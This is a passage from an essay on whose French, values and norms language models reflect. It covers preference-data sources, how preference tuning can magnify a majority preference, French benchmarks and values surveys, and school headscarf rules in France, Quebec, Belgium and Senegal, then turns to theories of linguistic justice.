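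Translation out of French can also remove information. *PALMs* (2026) trained separate models on the preferences of people in India, Brazil, France and Italy, including 92,348 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from France. It first translated the French into English so that differences of language wouldn't confuse the comparison between countries. This makes sense for a study of attitudes, but the translated data is useless for learning a norm of French. If a rater had preferred an answer with *soixante-dix* to one with *septante*, both would now contain "seventy".

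### Who rates the French answers?

The largest openly available source of French preferences is probably compar:IA, which France's culture ministry and digital directorate launched in October 2024. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French.

Nobody can tell which countries these votes came from. Termignon and colleagues explain that the site requires no account and collects no information about age, education or location, which protects privacy and encourages people to take part. The site has spread through French schools and universities, and Pix, a French platform for digital skills, was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Most voters are therefore probably in France, though this is an inference. *compar:IA* acknowledges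 that the missing information makes it impossible to reweight the votes to correct an imbalance.

The same problem affects anyone who reuses the data. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,293 French comparisons from the site, all with a winner chosen by the voter, to study how formatting, length and variety of vocabulary affect the result. "French" refers only to the language, so an analyst can work out whether voters like bullet points, but not whether voters in Dakar and Lyon like the same answers.

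The Community Alignment dataset records where its raters live. Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited 3,603 people for Meta in the United States, India, Brazil, Italy and France (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The 505 in France were native French speakers. There were no raters in Belgium, Switzerland, Canada or any African country, so the dataset's French-language preferences are those of people living in France.

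The French raters are not a cross-section of France either. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in it so that staff could check the quality. Half of the French group had at least some postgraduate education. The instructions told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, which is better for this purpose than applying company rules written in California. But raters who work in English every day may accept English borrowings more readily than other people in France. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent populations that speak no English, though they didn't study borrowings.

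PRISM, an earlier and widely used dataset, is of almost no use for French. Of its 1,500 participants, 14 were born in France and 12 lived there, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Only about 1% of its comparisons are in a language other than English. A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026), brought back 530 of the participants, two of whom lived in France. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries, but France is nearly absent from it.

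Companies also collect preferences privately, and those raters may come from many more countries. The public data can't show whether they do.

### Raters can only choose from what they see

A rater's nationality makes no difference if all the answers follow the same norm. A rater in Geneva who prefers *septante* cannot choose it if both answers use *soixante-dix*.

Zhang and colleagues showed this problem in an experiment on values rather than language varieties. They had GPT-4o rate answers to questions from PRISM, always favouring one kind of value, such as traditional values, and then trained models on its choices. When the candidate answers were ordinary samples from a model, most expressed similar values, and training had little effect. A small Llama model trained to favour traditional values beat its original version in 49% of comparisons, no better than chance.

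They then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The trained model won 81% of comparisons. Only the candidate answers had changed, while the questions and the artificial rater stayed the same, so this is stronger causal evidence than any stage of the English study provides. It suggests that hiring raters in Dakar would achieve little unless some of the answers they compare contain Senegalese usage. A developer could request such answers explicitly, provided the model can write them.

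### How a majority taste becomes nearly uniform output

Preference tuning can also exaggerate a majority. The following example uses invented shares to show how. Suppose that raters compare two answers to the same question. Answer A follows the norm of France and answer B follows another country's, and they are otherwise equally good. Of the raters, 90% come from France, and 80% of these prefer A. The other 10% come from elsewhere, and only 10% of them prefer A. The overall support for A is:

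0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Developers commonly turn such votes into a reward, a number that stands for how good an answer is, by using the Bradley–Terry model. compar:IA uses the same model to rank chatbots. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two rewards, r_A − r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Solving this for the gap when P is 0.73 gives:

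r_A − r_B = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99

The reward no longer contains information about the raters' countries, so it doesn't show that most people outside France preferred B. Their disagreement looks the same as random inconsistency among people who share the same taste.

The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward without changing too much. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and the KL penalty, β, sets how much each unit of movement costs. The best trade-off between reward and movement has a known formula:

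new odds of A = old odds of A × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

The odds of A are the chance of producing A divided by the chance of producing B. Suppose the model was equally likely to produce either, so the old odds are 1, and β is 0.2. The new odds are exp(0.99 / 0.2), or about 144 to 1 using the unrounded gap. The model therefore produces A about 99.3% of the time, although 27% of the raters preferred B.

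The exaggeration comes from the penalty. Dividing by 0.2 raises the raters' odds, 2.7 to 1, to the fifth power. With a penalty of 1, the model would match the raters and produce A 73% of the time. With 0.05, B would practically disappear. Zhang and colleagues used both of the lower values in direct preference optimisation, a common method that aims for the same solution. They used 0.05 for most runs and 0.2 for one in which the model had otherwise begun to repeat itself or count upwards.

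Changing the mix of raters can reverse the model's default. If half of the raters had come from outside France and everyone had kept the same tastes, support for A would have been 45%, and the model would have produced A only about 27% of the time. This calculation does not establish whether the two groups should have equal weight.

In real training, developers usually stop before the model reaches the ideal solution, and answers differ in many ways at once. Termignon and colleagues note that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers. If those features decided most votes and the regional wording gave A only 52% support, the model would produce A about 60% of the time by the same calculation. The effect is therefore strong only if raters notice the difference and care about it.

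*Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, by Lerner and Yvon, examines how well models translate speeches from different political parties. The quality of a finished model's translations correlated with how well the same model predicted the speeches straight after pretraining. Lerner and Yvon conclude that political biases seem to come from pretraining and change little afterwards.

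This doesn't contradict the Bradley–Terry example. Ordinary raters rarely compare translations of party speeches, so tuning provides little signal that would change how a model handles them. When Painter and colleagues labelled answers by dialect, tuning did change their models' English. The most likely explanation for French is that pretraining causes most of the tilt towards France, and preference tuning strengthens it where raters consistently reward it.

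### When a test of French is a test of France

Benchmarks come last in a model's development, but they affect the next model because developers work to improve its scores. Ducel, Digoin-Caparros and colleagues point out in *Les benchmarks sont une source de biais des LLM* that benchmarks also serve as training data, so the norm in an answer key can pass directly into a model.

The United States was by far the most mentioned country in two of three popular English benchmarks examined. It accounted for 21.5% of all references to countries and nationalities in MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. In a test meant to measure common sense, 38 of the 1,140 annotated questions required specifically American knowledge, such as which state Ann Arbor is in. Many French benchmarks are translations of tests like MMLU, as *CARTE* observes. A high score on one of them may show little about a model's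 knowledge of France or Senegal.

French researchers have built original tests to fix this, but these tests tend to replace the United States with France. *CARTE*'s introduction cites the global importance of French as an official language of the United Nations, but its 3,132 questions cover only the 13 regions of European France, which excludes even French overseas regions such as Réunion. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the questions from documents that people had selected, and two volunteers checked a quarter of the drafts. One of the faults they flagged most often was that a question concerned another country. That is a fair objection in a test of France, but it means that a correct question about Belgium counted as a mistake.

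The name *CARTE* makes its scope clear, and the paper warns that a model optimised for French may do badly elsewhere in the French-speaking world. The score becomes misleading when a developer reports it as a measure of "French". Knowing a word from Brittany could raise a model's score through the benchmark's 220 questions on regional language, but knowing one from Abidjan would not.

In *EIFFEL*, Noel, Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand French idioms in context, with input from native French speakers. They wanted to know whether training mostly on English harms a model's French. Models trained on a higher proportion of French text did better on the idioms, an advantage that standard benchmarks had not shown. This suggests that a model can look competent on translated exams and still lack ordinary French.

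But *EIFFEL* compares French with English, not one country's French with another's. "Native French speakers" could come from Liège or Montreal as well as Paris, and a single score can't show whose idioms a model knows. Chocolatine's results suggest that more French text doesn't automatically help every variety. A developer who used *EIFFEL* alone might add millions of pages from France, see the score rise, and conclude that the model had improved for all French speakers.

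Tests of this kind still do some things that a broader benchmark might do badly. *CARTE* asks about particular places in enough detail to show that models do better on some regions of France than on others. It also checks whether a question is local by considering whether the answer would stay the same if the question named another region. The same check would work between countries. A question about school exams tests general knowledge if its answer is the same in Dakar and Paris, but if the answer changes, it tests whether the model answers for the right country. Local documents and reviewers would be essential, because two volunteers in France could not reliably judge what is ordinary in Dakar.

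## Whose culture and values does a model express in French?

Unlike questions about a country's school exams, questions about divorce or euthanasia have no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's answers in opinion polls. These comparisons suggest that in French, as in other languages, models tend towards the secular and liberal views common in rich Western countries. They show much less about whether those views match the views of people in Brussels, Montreal or Dakar, because studies that include French usually use France to represent all French speakers, and some studies leave French out because so many societies share it.

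### Measuring the gap between a model and a population

Most researchers measure a model's values with the World Values Survey or its European counterpart, the European Values Study. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers ask a model the survey's questions, usually in the language of the population they are studying, and calculate how far its answers are from that population's.

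Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, took 13 questions about whether an action, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, can be justified. The scale runs from 1 (never) to 10 (always). One of their measures is the root mean squared distance between two sets of answers. If mᵢ is the model's average answer to question i, pᵢ is the population's average answer and n is the number of questions, the distance is:

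d = √( (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ)² )

A distance of 0 means the averages are identical. The invented numbers below show how the choice of population affects the result.

| Can it be justified? | Model, in French | France | A West African country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Casual sex | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Cheating on taxes | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The model's distance from France is √((1 + 1 + 1)/3) = 1.0, and its distance from the West African country is √((16 + 16 + 0)/3), or about 3.3. The same French answers therefore look well aligned with France but badly aligned with the West African country.

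The choice of measure also affects the result. Many studies report a correlation, which shows whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. In this example, the correlation is above 0.97 for both countries because everyone accepts divorce most and tax cheating least. A researcher who reported only the correlation would conclude that the model suits both populations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found a similar problem with real data, where two common measures agreed only weakly. It also found that a model can match people's average answers without connecting its answers to different questions the way people do.

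A model's answers may also be too unstable to measure. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked each question in eight languages while varying the order of the options, whether letters or numbers labelled them, and the last character of the prompt, none of which should matter. This produced 5,760 versions of every question. Only seven of more than thirty models were consistent enough for further study. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most frequent answer in 59% of the versions on average, or 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as the same answer. A difference between a model's French and German answers means little if reordering the options would produce one just as large.

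### Does the language of the question change the answer?

Labat and colleagues asked whether a multilingual model is like a polyglot, who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a crowd of monolingual speakers, each with their own opinions. They used questions translated by professional survey teams to avoid machine translation errors. The consistent models gave the same answer in every language on some questions, but on others their answers differed reliably between languages, so neither description fitted.

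Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, found a larger effect. They gave 15 models the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place a person on two 20-point scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In one condition they asked in English but told the model to answer as a citizen of a particular country, such as France. In another they changed the language and mentioned no nationality. The models' positions lay an average of 1.24 points from their centre when the nationality varied, and 3.15 points when the language varied.

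They then combined the two conditions and made 30 statistical comparisons for language and 30 for nationality. Changing the language made a significant difference in 19 comparisons, and changing the nationality did so in 11.

The results from Helwe and colleagues do not establish that each language carries its own political culture. The researchers used machine translation, and they suspect that bad translation may explain why every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement in Thai. The models' average position was also closer to the middle of both scales when the language varied. Poor understanding of some languages could explain this, since confused answers tend to cancel out. The study included only one version of French, and the researchers say they ignored regional variants such as Quebec French. They did not compare any result with a population's real opinions.

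The journalist Kelsey Piper tested newer models and saw far less variation. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), she paid people to translate 15 questions based on the World Values Survey into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model each question three times in each language. On most questions, the models gave the same secular, liberal answers in every language. For instance, they all rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. However, the models refused borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese.

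Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English before answering in another language, which might explain the uniformity of its answers. Her sample was small, but she used human translators and checked how much the answers varied within a single language, so her result is a useful warning against mistaking random variation for cultural differences.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 real conversations in which users asked its model Claude for help with something subjective. It compared 20 languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth and encouragement in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards accuracy and criticism in English and Russian, with French at neither extreme. Two people who asked about the same business plan in different languages could therefore come away with different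 ideas of its quality, even if Claude gave both the same opinion on abortion. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences or which of them users would want.

The language of a question can also affect practical advice. *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how three models rate universities, cities and travel destinations in six languages, including French. The models often favoured places where people speak the language of the question. For example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese. A model that treats France as the home of French could steer a student in Dakar who asks where to apply towards Paris.

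### Western, American or French?

Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, their 13 questions in the languages of the surveys, ten times each. They then compared its answers with those of people in each country. The match was best for English-speaking and Western European countries and generally worse elsewhere.

The pattern varied with the subject. The model condemned fare-dodging, bribery and tax cheating almost without exception in every language, and more severely than most populations do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers for different countries were much closer together than the populations' own answers, and fell in the range typical of Western countries. The direction of this shift is less certain than the narrowing, because one passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West,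 while the discussion implies that it is more permissive. On political violence, however, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

"Western" still covers France, Quebec and the United States. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tried to separate American values from local ones. It tested three Gemma and three OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, but not in French. Without naming a country, the researchers asked each model to imagine the replies of a group of survey respondents, rather than give its own opinion. They calculated the share of imagined replies in favour of each proposition and compared it with that in the real surveys.

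Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. For Gemma, better language skills were associated with values closer to local ones in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and the relationship was negative in Dutch. A model's consistency in answering predicted its score better than its language skills did.

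Neither result transfers easily to French. The Dutch result shows that a model can write a European language well and still lean towards American opinions. The Portuguese result shows that this doesn't always happen, and Portuguese is more like French because several countries share it and it has a lot of text. The differences are also hard to measure. The best models reached a correlation of only about 0.4 with their target population, while the correlations between most countries in the study are between 0.7 and 0.95.

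The case for an American influence on French answers rests more on observation. Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist at France's national research centre, the CNRS, described this influence in La Croix's *L’IA, une vision du monde très biaisée* (2023). She noticed that ChatGPT by default answered like an American schoolchild, in five paragraphs with an introduction, three ideas and a conclusion. French schools teach a different form, the *dissertation*, usually in two or three parts. Mathieu said that a model turns text in any language into the same kind of numerical representation, which it uses to find the most probable continuation. English dominated the data that shaped this representation, making up 93% of the training text of GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, while French made up 1.8%.

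Her example is more than three years old and concerns the structure of an essay, not moral opinions. But it shows that a reply in flawless Parisian French can still organize its argument the way an American teacher would expect. Its moral assumptions may be American too, and correcting the French would change neither the structure nor the assumptions.

A poor match between a model's values and a population's is not always a fault. Piper argues that a model is simply right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, and she would not want a sexist model for people with sexist views. Her argument is strong on that question but less helpful where people who share liberal values disagree, as they do over religious dress in schools.

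### Which population stands for French?

Some researchers avoid shared languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) left French, Spanish and Portuguese out of a values test because they are spoken across diverse regions and cultures. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) preferred languages largely confined to one country for a similar reason, although its list includes German. Avoiding shared languages makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves French speakers with little evidence about the models they use.

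The studies that do include French differ in what they compare it with.

| Study | French tested? | Population that stood for French |
|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual != Multicultural* | No | None |
| Vicario and colleagues | Yes | All of France, and parts of Switzerland, Canada and Andorra |
| Helwe and colleagues | Yes, by machine translation | None, as they made no comparison with survey answers |
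| Labat and colleagues | Yes, with France's questionnaire | None, as they compared languages with one another |

Vicario and colleagues weighted the model's answers by the languages that survey staff had used in each country. The French answers counted for 100% of France's score, 25% of Switzerland's, 23% of Canada's and less than 1% of Andorra's. The rest of Canada's score came from English, so Quebec had no score of its own. Belgium and every French-speaking country south of the Sahara were absent. Morocco, Tunisia and Lebanon were included, but their surveys were in Arabic.

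The method also makes it impossible to find differences within a language. The model's one set of German answers was used for both Germany and Austria. If the study had included Senegal with a French questionnaire, Senegal would have been compared with the same model answers as France, and any difference between their scores would have come only from the people surveyed.

Adding Senegal would not be simple, because the World Values Survey has done little polling in French-speaking Africa. Its latest completed wave, from 2017 to 2022, includes Morocco and Tunisia but no French-speaking country further south. Earlier waves covered Burkina Faso and Mali in 2007, Rwanda in 2007 and 2012, and Algeria. A target built from those earlier surveys would combine opinions well over a decade old with recent ones from France.

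Even in the African countries it covers, the survey seldom records people's views in French. It translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks as a first language. French would probably qualify in Côte d'Ivoire but in few other African countries.

Afrobarometer, a network that polls people across Africa, has much better coverage. Its 2021–2023 round included Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Burkina Faso, Benin, Togo, Niger, Guinea, Cameroon, Gabon, Congo-Brazzaville, Madagascar, Morocco and Tunisia. It left out the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has one of the largest French-speaking populations in the world. The survey's questions are mostly about democracy, government, public services and living conditions, with a few on tolerance of neighbours who differ in religion or sexuality. The two surveys would need matching questions before a researcher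 could combine Afrobarometer's data with the World Values Survey's data on divorce and euthanasia.

A national average is an imperfect target because the people who use a model in French may not be representative of their country. Afrobarometer interviews people in the language they choose, and many Senegalese don't choose French. Senegalese who write to a chatbot in French are likely to be more urban and to have had more schooling than the average citizen, so their opinions may differ. Surveys also can't settle how much weight each country should have in a common French target, which is a question of fairness.

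### Haiti and France

Surveys also leave out most of what people mean by culture. In *Culture et acculturation des grands modèles de langue*, Valette (2025) criticises work on language models for reducing culture to moral values. A model could match a population's answers to every question about divorce without knowing what people there cook on a public holiday.

*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (Clervilsson and Guo, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge. Haiti's official languages are French and Haitian Creole, a separate language with much vocabulary of French origin. Native Creole speakers wrote sentences with a gap for the model to fill. In one, the missing answer was the dish that every Haitian household cooks on 1 January, traditionally *soup joumou*, a pumpkin soup that marks the country's independence. Other sentences were about music, festivals, authors, national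 heroes and places. The researchers then translated some of the sentences that mentioned no country into French and compared the results for food, musical groups and places.

Mistral Medium, a French company's model, performed better overall on knowledge of France than of Haiti. The gap was widest for places, partly because the model often wrote the French form of a Haitian name. The researchers counted only exact matches with their list, so *Port-au-Prince* would be marked wrong if the list had only the Creole *Pòtoprens*, even though both names refer to the same city. The larger Mistral model gave suitable Haitian answers less often than Mistral Medium.

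This comparison mixes language with culture, since the questions about Haiti were in Creole and those about France were in French. The Creole answers may understate what the model has learned about Haiti. The study did not ask about Haiti in French, which is the test that matters most for French. A Haitian lawyer or civil servant may well use French, and might get better answers than the study suggests, or answers about France.

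The second part of the study avoids this problem, because the model wrote stories in Creole about both Haitian and French characters. It tended to describe characters with Haitian names as hardworking, resilient and generous, often in stories about poverty. Characters with French names were more often thoughtful, reserved or methodical, and had more adventures. The adjectives for Haitian characters are all compliments, but they fit a narrower range of lives. Clervilsson and Guo used the same model to write the stories and to pick out the adjectives, which may have exaggerated the contrast, although they broadly found the same contrast when they read the stories themselves. Nobody appears to have repeated the test in French with characters from Dakar, Liège and Lyon.

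### Religious dress at school

Suppose a girl asks a chatbot in French whether she may wear a headscarf at school. She doesn't say which country she lives in, and her French would be correct in any French-speaking country.

The law of 15 March 2004 forbids pupils in French public schools, up to the end of the lycée, to wear signs or clothes that conspicuously show a religious affiliation. This covers a headscarf but not a small cross. The law does not apply to universities or private schools. In 2023 the education ministry applied it to the abaya, a long loose dress, and France's highest administrative court refused to suspend the decision. Public school teachers may not wear any religious sign at work, because public servants must be neutral.

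Quebec's ban on religious signs in schools applies to staff but not to pupils. Pupils may wear headscarves, but a 2025 law requires them to keep their faces uncovered. A challenge to the 2019 law on state secularism reached the Supreme Court of Canada, so an answer that was right when a developer collected the training text may need checking later.

Belgium has no national rule on religious signs in schools, because its language communities run education. The Dutch-speaking community's own school network forbids pupils to wear visible religious signs. French-speaking schools have long set their own rules, and most ban the headscarf. Even if the user says that the girl lives in Brussels, the answer still depends on which school she attends.

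Senegal's constitution calls the republic *laïque* (secular), as France's does. But the country has no general ban on headscarves in public schools, and many pupils wear them. In the best-known dispute over headscarves, a private Catholic school in Dakar, the Institution Sainte-Jeanne-d'Arc, turned away girls who wore them in 2019. The government objected, and the school took the girls back under a compromise.

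The shared vocabulary makes mistakes more likely. *Laïcité* is the principle behind the bans in both France and Quebec, but the bans apply to different people. In Senegal the same principle coexists with headscarves in class. In Belgium the usual legal term is *neutralité*, while *laïcité* can also refer to an organised secular humanist movement that the state funds alongside the churches. A model that infers the rule from the word *laïcité* will tend to give the French rule, because so much of the text about *laïcité* comes from France.

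The answer therefore depends on the country, whether the school is public or private, and whether the person is a pupil or a member of staff. In Belgium it also depends on the school's own regulations. If the girl has mentioned none of this, the model could reply that public schools in France forbid the headscarf, that those in Quebec and Senegal generally allow pupils to wear it, and that in Belgium the rule varies by school. It could then ask where she studies.

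If she asks whether the ban is right, knowing the country is not enough, because the model's answer may still include a foreign judgement. In an early example, researchers asked GPT-3 to summarise the 2003 report of the Stasi commission, which had recommended banning religious signs in French schools. According to La Croix, the model concluded that the French government was "not a democracy", which the newspaper saw as an Anglo-American view of *laïcité*. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and a current model would be unlikely to make such a crude mistake. But a summary should report the commission's reasons, whatever the model's training text suggests about them.

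The opposite mistake would be to tell a girl in Dakar that a secular state requires bare heads in class, as if this followed from the meaning of the word. Supporters of the French law argue that it protects pupils from pressure and keeps religious conflict out of school. Opponents argue that it excludes Muslim girls in particular and restricts their freedom of religion. People in all four places hold each of these views, so an answer that presents one as a country's value should attribute it to a court, a government or the majority in a particular survey.

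## Is it unfair to hold every French speaker to one standard?

Whether a pupil in Abidjan deserves to lose marks for writing *chicotter*, a word that educated Ivorians use, depends on what French speakers in different countries owe one another. A survey can show what people in Senegal think about divorce, but it can't settle this question. Political philosophers have studied the related problem of linguistic justice, or how a state should treat citizens who speak different languages. Fewer have written about fairness between varieties of a single language, which the philosopher Helder De Schutter calls "intralinguistic justice".

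*What are just language policies?* (Morales-Gálvez and Riera-Gil, 2021) sets out two premises that most of this literature starts from: only individuals matter morally for their own sake, and institutions should give equal consideration to people's different ideas of a good life. A language therefore has no claim to survive or stay pure apart from the interests of the people who value it, and the same must hold for a variety of a language. So what matters is how each norm affects people, and neither the elegance of Parisian French nor the originality of Ivorian French carries weight in itself.

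### The case for a common norm

Morales-Gálvez and Riera-Gil list four interests people have in a widely shared language. It helps them take part in democratic debate, move from place to place, and advance in work and education, and it reduces the cost of managing many languages. Their list concerns whole languages, but most of it also applies to a shared written standard.

Suppose a nurse trains in Abidjan with textbooks in standard French. She can follow a Belgian drug leaflet, sit a professional examination in France and apply for a post in Montreal. If her school had taught only local usage, she would have had to learn standard French later, at her own expense. Children from rich families would still learn it, because they travel and can attend private schools. Poorer children depend on what the state school teaches, so sparing them standard French could widen the gap between rich and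 poor.

Teaching one norm is also cheaper. A dictionary for Togo costs about as much to write as one for France, but France has several times as many people to pay for it. Countries that share a standard can share textbooks and teachers.

Many speakers want the common norm for themselves. In PRESLAF, the survey of French in Africa and elsewhere, most respondents said they mainly spoke standard French. In Quebec, 76.8% of 2,200 people surveyed in 2004 agreed that the correct French taught in schools should be "international French". Remysen and Rheault (2023) report this result in *Le français au Québec*, a review of sixty years of research on attitudes, and note that the term usually refers to the norm of France.

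These are good reasons to have a common norm and to teach it to everyone. They are weaker reasons for taking that norm from Paris, since any widely known standard would work, including one that several countries had written together. They also don't require everyone to write alike, since a reader in Lyon can learn in a minute that *septante* means seventy.

### Who bears the cost?

Conforming to a single standard takes much more effort for some speakers than for others. A child in Paris whose parents went to university hears much of the standard at home, while a child in Abidjan may have to unlearn forms that everyone around her uses.

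The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who writes about English as Europe's common language, has proposed that people should share the burden of a common language in proportion to what they gain from it. To apply this to a common norm with invented figures, suppose knowing the norm is worth 10 units to each child, and the effort of learning it is 2 units for a Parisian child and 6 for an Ivorian child. Both gain, so neither would be better off without the norm. But because they benefit equally, under his proposal each should bear half of the total effort of 8 units, so the Ivorian child bears 2 too many.

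France could compensate for the difference by helping to pay for schools in Abidjan. Examiners could also reduce the Ivorian child's burden directly by accepting established local words. The Parisian would only have to recognise a few more words.

Some of the harm is personal. Remysen and Rheault describe a 1975 experiment in which 211 Quebecers aged 17 and 18 judged a Quebec speaker who shifted his accent towards that of the French person he was talking to. Half thought the shift helped him make a better impression, but 94% saw it as a loss of Quebec identity. He could therefore lose standing with some listeners whether or not he shifted his accent, a problem the speaker from France did not have.

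A single standard can also deprive people of work. In 2023 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) hired a Paris studio to translate one of its podcasts, on the grounds that a translation made in Quebec would not suit international distribution. It backed down after a public outcry, according to Remysen (2024), in *Comment les Québécoises et Québécois perçoivent-ils le français ?*. The argument for a common norm partly supports the CBC's original decision, since a podcast for the world should be easy to follow everywhere. But professional translators in Montreal can write for an international audience too, and the CBC seems to have judged them by where they worked.

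The people who bear the greatest burden from the norm also tend to have the least say in it. Quebecers can influence their own language office, but Ivorians have no comparable body and no vote in the Académie française, which elects its own members. Ivorians could fairly object to this even if every rule were sensible, just as people may object to a good law that a foreign parliament has passed for them. People in Abidjan are free to ignore a Parisian dictionary in private conversation, but much less free to do so in an examination that decides who goes on to the lycée.

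### *Glottophobie* and parity of esteem

The sociolinguist Philippe Blanchet uses the word *glottophobie* for discrimination against people because of how they speak. In an interview with Berthier (2018), he said it includes contempt, hatred, aggression and exclusion, on the pretext that someone speaks a language, or a variety of a language, that others judge incorrect or illegitimate. He chose the word to emphasize the people who suffer this treatment. In his view, contempt for an accent is contempt for the person who has it, because the way people speak is part of who they are.

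This definition explicitly covers varieties of French, and one of Blanchet's examples is the accent of southern France. In the second edition of *Discriminations*, his book on the subject, Blanchet (2019) recalls the reaction when the politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon mocked a journalist's Toulouse accent on camera in 2018. He took the reaction as a sign of how sensitive people had become to such treatment.

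Holding people to a standard is less clearly *glottophobie*. The word "pretext" suggests asking whether the requirement serves the task. If a call centre rejects an applicant whom every customer would understand, it is using language as a pretext. Requiring court clerks to write formal French does serve the task, as long as the court accepts the formal French of its own country.

Blanchet goes further in the case of schools. In the subtitle of *Post-face en forme de coup de gueule* (Blanchet, 2010), he calls for teaching based on the diversity of the language and condemns "the ideology of normative teaching" for its *glottophobic* discrimination. The criticism fits a teacher who shames pupils for their French, but it is too broad if it also covers one who explains the examination norm without disparaging how they speak at home. Pupils who need that norm would be worse off if she didn't teach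 it.

Van Parijs's idea of parity of esteem is about the relative status of languages. When one language becomes the common medium, speakers of the others may feel that they count for less. Sharing the burden of learning the common language doesn't remove this feeling. He proposes giving each language a territory where it has priority in schools and public institutions, and where newcomers have to learn it.

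He developed this idea for separate languages, and only part of it applies to varieties of one language. The reason for it still holds, because a Quebecer can feel slighted when others treat her French as a defective copy of someone else's. The remedy is less suitable. Quebec has the institutions to put its own standard first, but a newcomer from Lyon already speaks French and needs no compulsory course in it, so coercion is less justified. Abidjan has no codified Ivorian standard to put first, and many people there say they want the school norm. Parity there would have to mean something more modest, such as dictionaries that record educated Ivorian usage without presenting it as a curiosity.

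### Oakes's pluricentric linguistic justice

A country could end *glottophobie* and still have no say in which French its schools teach. Leigh Oakes, a linguist at Queen Mary University of London, developed the idea of pluricentric linguistic justice to address the question of who has authority over the language.

Linguists usually consider three dimensions when deciding whether a language has several centres. The political dimension is whether the varieties have separate states or governments behind them. The linguistic dimension is how far the varieties differ and whether anyone has codified them. The attitudinal dimension is whether speakers regard their variety as legitimate. Oakes adds an ethical dimension, which is whether there are moral reasons to recognise a national standard.

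The addition is necessary because the other three describe a situation without showing whether it is fair. Côte d'Ivoire is a sovereign state, but an Ivorian minister can't decide from that whether to commission a dictionary. Codification is a poor test of who deserves a standard, because it depends on who had money and power in the past. Attitudes have a similar weakness, since people who have always heard that their French is bad may not claim it as their own.

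*Pluricentric linguistic justice in Quebec* (Oakes, 2019) describes pluricentric linguistic justice as a framework for judging the ethics of setting and enforcing local norms. Setting a norm means deciding what counts as correct, and enforcing it means attaching consequences to that decision. The difference is important because Quebec could be right to define its own standard and still be wrong to penalise a teacher from Dakar for not using it. A language model helps set a norm when it writes millions of letters in one variety, and it enforces one when it marks *chicotter* as a mistake in a pupil's essay.

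Oakes weighs arguments about the instrumental function of language, which is mainly communication, against arguments about identity. Arguments from communication can support a local norm as well as the widest one, which the nurse's case seemed to favour, because most people communicate mostly where they live. A school in Montreal that invited parents to a meeting *après le dîner* in the Parisian sense would confuse them. Morales-Gálvez and Riera-Gil criticise theories of linguistic justice for treating communication too simply and setting it against identity. Their criticism supports a local standard here, since the Montreal school needs one to be understood.

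Arguments from identity usually appeal to autonomy or dignity. The argument from autonomy, which the philosopher Will Kymlicka developed, is that people choose how to live from the options their culture offers, and that language gives them access to those options. This is a strong reason to protect French in North America, but a weaker reason to protect Quebec French against the French of France, because a Quebecer who had to write like a Parisian would still have access to most of Quebec's culture.

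Dignity is the better argument for a national standard. People identify with the way they speak, and if everything local counts as substandard, then even their best-educated compatriots speak badly. Remysen and Rheault report that in the 1970s, 77% of people interviewed in Quebec's Estrie region said they did not speak well. A norm that most of a society believes it fails to meet harms self-respect, and a local standard can reduce that harm without making anyone harder to understand.

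The framework could support a local standard in Quebec, where people can codify and teach it at a reasonable cost, but a jointly written norm for a group of smaller countries. The framework's weakness is that it treats countries as the natural units, although many of the people a norm disadvantages live in the same country as those who set it.

### What do Quebecers consider fair?

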